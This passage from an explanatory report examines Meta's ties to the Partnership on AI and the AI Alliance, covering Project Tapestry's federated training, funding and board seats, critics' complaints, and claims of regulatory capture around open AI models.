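He also expects openness to win. In the late 1990s, companies had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems to run an internet service, but within a few years free software had largely replaced them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because volunteers could write that software on ordinary computers, while training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power.

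LeCun rejected the argument that open models should be restricted because they could be misused. Richardson reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* that LeCun compared a ban on security grounds to trying to limit the printing press. He argued that current language models are not yet smart, so they are not dangerous, and that having a recipe for a weapon is not the same as building one.

This is the weakest part of his case. The distinction between a recipe and a weapon makes sense for biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory skill. It applies much less to cyberattacks, which NIST feared models could automate, because software can do the damage itself. If models are safe only because they are not smart, they also become less safe as they improve. The project LeCun now advises aims to build a more capable model than any other.

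The Alliance appointed LeCun its chief science advisor in April 2026, after he left Meta. He was also chairman of his new company, AMI Labs, and did not speak for Meta in this role. Vaughan-Nichols includes the Alliance among the ventures LeCun helped launch after leaving Meta, but it was more than two years old by then.

When he was appointed, LeCun criticized open weights more sharply than Meta ever had reason to. "Most of the world downloads the result," he wrote in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. "Almost no one shapes the process." That description fits Llama, which Meta trained itself and released while he was its chief AI scientist.

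### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry is the Alliance's attempt to let more people shape the process. The AI Alliance launched it together with LeCun's appointment. The project uses federated training, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data:

1. Each participant receives a copy of a shared base model.
2. The participant trains the copy on its own data and computers.
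3. It sends back the changes to the model's weights and keeps the data.
4. A central team reviews the changes, merges them into the base model and sends out the improved version.

The participants then repeat the cycle. They can also adapt the base model to their own languages, laws or industries, and each owns the version it makes. Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, wants the technical design, rather than promises, to protect participants if a partner changes its strategy. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes plans to record every contribution and to reverse individual ones. Reversing a contribution would repair the shared model, but not copies that people had already downloaded.

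Private data can leak even if it stays local, because a model can memorise parts of it during training and its weights can then carry that information elsewhere. Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead the design, acknowledged this risk in the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, and one of the project's working groups is to study such leaks.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* also depends at first on the kind of release that LeCun criticised. According to its technical site, participants will start from an existing open-weight model and move to their own models once they have enough computing power and data.

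The main partners are the publicly funded Indian AI project BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic (which Nguyen runs). IBM staff are prominent among the organisers. Meta is not listed as a partner, and nobody from Meta is listed as attending the planning workshop in Paris in May 2026.

The project completed its first milestone on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. Training continued at the remaining sites when one lost its connection. This showed that the basic method could work between institutions in different countries, but it also revealed three problems:

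- **Merging:** With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse.
- **Unequal computers:** The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one. It finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner.
- **Culture:** Training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

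The first two problems matter because the project is meant for countries with very different resources. Frequent merging requires good connections, and participants with slower machines may contribute little to the shared model. The third is central to LeCun's argument, because a model that only answers surveys differently does little for cultural diversity. The Alliance published this result under the heading "What didn't work" and made it a subject of the next round of tests, planned for September to November.

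The milestone's headline findings don't compare the models with the leading ones, so they offer little evidence that the project can reach its goal of beating them. The Alliance planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. It does not expect to attempt one on the scale of the leading models before summer 2027, and then only if it can find enough computing power, data and money.

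## Who pays for and runs the coalitions, and whether they lobby for Meta

Meta could most easily use a coalition to lobby if it controlled the coalition's money or board. At PAI, it has one of 17 directors and is one of many donors. The AI Alliance offered Meta a much bigger role in 2025, as co-chair of two boards, but the Alliance's leadership pages have never listed anyone in those seats.

### PAI's money

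PAI began with multi-year grants from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM, and Microsoft, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Companies that join as partners also make a donation every year. In 2017 and 2018 PAI took in $17.7 million and spent only $3.8 million, which left it with a large reserve. It then ran a deficit for five years, as the tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show:

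| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). In May 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund for projects that serve the public.

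PAI's published totals do not show how much Meta gives, but its tax return for 2024 gives a rough idea of how much it depends on large donors. According to figures in Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), PAI received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024, more than $15 million of it from donors who each gave over about $700,000. Those donors could be foundations as well as companies.

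PAI treats companies' main donations as general support, so a company cannot tie that money to a particular project. This makes it harder to buy a favourable report. But a company that dislikes PAI's advice can still stop donating, and PAI would struggle if several corporate donors did so at once.

### Meta's seat on PAI's board

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organisations. In November 2026, PAI's *Our Team* page listed seven directors from companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and seven from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and Brown University. It gave no employer for the other three. The board approves PAI's overall strategy and admits new partners, but PAI says that directors do not decide the conclusions of individual projects.

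Four people have held Meta's seat:

- **Yann LeCun**, the director of FAIR when PAI began, served until November 2018.
- **Joaquin Quiñonero Candela**, a director of engineering, replaced him and last appears in the filing for 2021.
- **Joelle Pineau** was a managing director at Meta AI when she joined, according to Partnership on AI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity*. She appears in the filings for 2022 to 2024. Partnership on AI (2023) made her a vice chair that October, when she was Meta's vice-president of AI research.
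- **Rob Sherman** held the seat in 2026.

The first three led technical work. Sherman's background is in policy and privacy, and in 2024, as Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, he wrote to Scott Wiener opposing SB 1047, Wiener's California AI safety bill. With Sherman in its seat, Meta is more likely to bring its policy interests to PAI's board, but one director cannot impose them on the other sixteen.

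### The Alliance's charity and trade association

On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had formed two nonprofits. One is a charity, or 501(c)(3) in US tax law, for research and education. The other is a trade association, or 501(c)(6), for technology and advocacy.

A charity's donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates for office. A trade association promotes its members' shared business interests and can lobby for them without such a limit, but payments to it do not count as charitable gifts.

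Tax law defines lobbying only as trying to influence legislation. That excludes comments on an agency's guidelines, like the one the Alliance sent to NIST, so a charity can submit any number of them. PAI is also a 501(c)(3), and its 2024 return does not include Schedule C, the form on which charities report lobbying. This fits PAI's claim that it is not a lobbying organisation, but does not show how much PAI influences policy in other ways.

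The AI Alliance consists of a charity and a trade association, and their work overlaps. In June 2026 the Alliance still included "advocacy" in its description of the charity's work. The trade association charges membership fees, and its members "shape the standards and policy positions", according to the Alliance's *Leadership* page from August. The association can also raise money for Project Tapestry, the Alliance explained after a July webinar.

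This structure gives paying companies a direct way to influence the Alliance's policy positions. The 2025 announcement named Anthony Annunziata of IBM as co-chair of both boards and promised that a representative from Meta would serve alongside him. The leadership pages since then show a different outcome:

| Date | Charity's board | Trade association's board | Meta's seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata and a Meta representative as co-chairs, with four other seats | Annunziata and a Meta representative as co-chairs, with two other members | Promised on both boards |
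| April 2026 | Annunziata and three others named | Annunziata and two others named | "To be announced" on both |
| June 2026 | Annunziata and four others | Annunziata and two others | None listed |
| August 2026 | Annunziata as chairman, with five others, including LeCun | Annunziata alone | None listed |
| November 2026 | Five people, including LeCun | Nobody named | None listed |

The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page from April, ten months after the announcement, still showed a place reserved for Meta on both boards. Later pages omit those places without explaining why. Meta could still be a member of the Alliance without a board seat. LeCun's presence does not give Meta a representative, because he no longer works there.

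IBM had a much more visible role than Meta. Annunziata sat on both boards until at least August, and Agata Ferretti of IBM Research leads the Alliance's work in Europe. By November, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page no longer listed Annunziata on either board. It listed no one on the board of the trade association, so the public cannot tell from it who oversees the half of the Alliance that can lobby without limit.

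### The complaint that PAI did not change its members

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined PAI hoping to influence companies, but resigned in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", and that civil society had an ever smaller role.

The letter also described a disagreement about policy. Access Now wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance. PAI had published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. PAI's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, and the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans.

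PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said some companies had already made "incremental choices" because of PAI, and one of her examples was Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. She also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency, but would not name the companies involved.

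The deepfake contest is a poor example of a company changing its behaviour, because Facebook built the contest's dataset and had its own reasons to want better detectors. The request for patience was more reasonable in 2020 than it would be now. Since then, Meta has most clearly acted on PAI's advice in what FAIR wrote about its OPT-175B model, but that concerned documentation more than how the company ran its business.

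Access Now's complaint that PAI would not back a ban on facial recognition is weaker evidence of corporate control. A group that seeks consensus between sellers of the technology and supporters of a ban will probably end up with no position, whoever funds it. But that outcome suited the sellers, who could continue unless a government stopped them.

PAI has since stopped listing several other critical members. The partner list in its 2025 annual report includes the ACLU but not Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or Human Rights Watch, all of which belonged in 2020. The report does not give a reason, so their absence does not prove that they shared Access Now's view.

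### The charge that "ethical AI" held off the law

Rodrigo Ochigame argued more broadly in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies had promoted talk of ethics to avoid legal limits on their products. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to PAI.

Ochigame distinguished three possible outcomes for a technology: voluntary principles with no law, a moderate law that requires technical adjustments, and a law that restricts or bans the technology. Ochigame argued that companies could accept the first two, and that work on "fair" or "unbiased" algorithms steered attention towards them. Facebook contributed to that work. In 2018 it announced Fairness Flow, a tool for finding bias, and in January 2019 it gave $7.5 million to set up an AI ethics centre in Munich.

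Ochigame's main evidence about PAI concerned S.B. 10, a California law to end cash bail. The law expanded the use of algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to help write a statement on the law for the state's Judicial Council, telling them that "there is room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated unfair detention as a technical problem that better data could solve. One colleague wrote that having the ACLU and MIT as members served "a legitimating function" for PAI.

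The staff's message is good evidence that PAI wanted to influence a law while describing itself as merely a resource for policymakers, but much weaker evidence that it did so for its corporate members. Ochigame acknowledged that none of the major companies in PAI sold these risk assessment tools. PAI also added to the final statement that many experts thought it unjust to detain people on a score alone, without an individual hearing. VentureBeat later described PAI as opposing the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment.

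Ochigame answered that PAI could be critical because so little money was at stake. Facial recognition was a bigger market, and Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon all worked on it. PAI's later silence on whether to ban facial recognition fits this explanation. But these are only two cases, and the civil society members' demand for a ban would have made agreement difficult anyway.

People close to PAI shared some of Ochigame's doubts. Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, complained in a private message that PAI would "water down" what his lab tried to say about such algorithms. According to The Intercept, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed in January 2019 how "AI ethics" had become a whitewashing effort, though they said they had started with better intentions. If they were right, PAI became useful to companies partly because of how it developed, whatever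 its founders had planned. None of this evidence shows that Facebook directed PAI's work.

### Openness and training data

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 but not its training data, so outsiders could not search the data for copyrighted books or private information, or repeat the training to check Meta's results.

Lazzaro reported that the researchers who called Meta's "open source" label "borderline dishonest" argued that Llama 2 failed key criteria for open source. She described a wider complaint that large companies called their systems open without disclosing important features, while using those systems to strengthen their hold on the market.

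A company can have sound reasons to keep training data private. It may not have the right to redistribute other people's work, and the data may contain personal details. But those reasons don't justify calling the model open source, so the criticism of Meta's label was fair.

In the Scientific American opinion essay *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, Wai Chee Dimock raised different objections to the Alliance's founders. Dimock criticised the pay and conditions of Meta's content moderators in Kenya and Meta's use of 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos to train an image generator. Dimock's complaints about secrecy were mainly aimed at OpenAI, and Dimock suggested that Llama might turn out to be safer than OpenAI's models because so many people could inspect it.

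The AI Alliance helped Meta's reputation for openness in 2024 by naming Llama as an example of a valuable open model, though it was not the first to call Llama open.

### Regulatory capture, alleged by both sides

When the Alliance launched, its founders accused their rivals of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to govern it. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach". He compared it to Microsoft's past opposition to free programs that competed with Windows and Office (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). LeCun had earlier accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favour their own models.

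The rivals did have a commercial interest in restricting open models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". Those incentives do not refute his safety argument, which was that a future AI system might be too powerful to release to everyone, for example because it could set up its own biological laboratory.

The same reasoning applies to IBM and Meta. Their interest in rules that protect open models is a reason to check their arguments carefully rather than dismiss them. O'Brien said both camps were lobbying hard for rules that favoured them. Padilla, whose job was to represent IBM to governments, was not a neutral source.

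*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, offers a more systematic way to study such claims by listing 27 mechanisms of capture. These include lobbying, "ethics washing", setting standards in industry consortia, and recruiting smaller organisations to oppose a policy. Critics have accused PAI or the Alliance of conduct that resembles several of them.

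The team then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Its members had collected 25 of the articles through their own reading, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the choice of articles strongly affected the results. Identifying the mechanisms also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion and dropped instances on which they could not agree.

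Birhane and colleagues measured how often news reports describe conduct that fits their categories. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list and counts are organised by mechanism and do not single out PAI or the AI Alliance, so the study cannot show whether the charge against either coalition is true.

It does provide a useful definition from earlier work, under which capture occurs when agencies "consistently adopt" policies that the companies they regulate prefer. The Alliance got much of what it wanted in 2024 from NIST, from the telecommunications agency NTIA and from California's governor. But many others had asked for similar things, and NIST kept its warnings about releasing model weights. One successful year of advocacy is too little to show that the agencies had been captured.

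### Whether the Alliance speaks for Meta

The case that the Alliance serves Meta's business is strongest for SB 1047. Sherman argued in his letter to Wiener that the bill would endanger the open models that startups and small businesses rely on. The Alliance made much the same argument when it called for a veto. Both were defending the open release of models, on which Meta had built its AI strategy.

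That agreement also has an innocent explanation, since universities and startups in the Alliance use open models and would have had reason to oppose the bill even if Meta had never joined. Lazzaro raised the possibility that the Alliance would benefit established companies, but thought that members such as CERN and the Linux Foundation provided some balance. Such members make it less likely that Meta could dictate a position, but when the Alliance takes a position that suits Meta, their membership makes it more persuasive.

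Meta could get policymakers' attention without either coalition. It reported spending about $24 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, nearly three times what PAI spent in total that year. Birhane and colleagues also mention a multimillion-dollar Meta advertising campaign that presented data centres as good for farming towns, and the tens of millions of dollars that Mark Zuckerberg and others in the industry have pledged for political campaigning. A coalition could add the support of universities, charities and scientific institutions, which Meta could not credibly supply itself.

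Meta's interests later began to diverge from the Alliance's message. In July 2025, less than six weeks after the Alliance promised Meta its two co-chairs, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly as AI approached superintelligence. The Alliance then became more critical of closed AI, whereas a coalition that spoke for Meta might have started to defend that caution. After its July 2026 webinar, the Alliance compared paid access to closed models with the "walled-garden internet" of the early 1990s. By then LeCun, its new science advisor, was complaining that most of the world had too little say even with open weights.

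A critic could reply that Meta used the Alliance while their interests matched and lost interest when they diverged. The empty board seats fit that account but do not show Meta's reasons. Even if that is true, Meta could not make the Alliance follow its change of direction. The charge fits IBM better, because IBM stayed on both boards longer and the Alliance's defence of open models continued to suit IBM, which releases its own.
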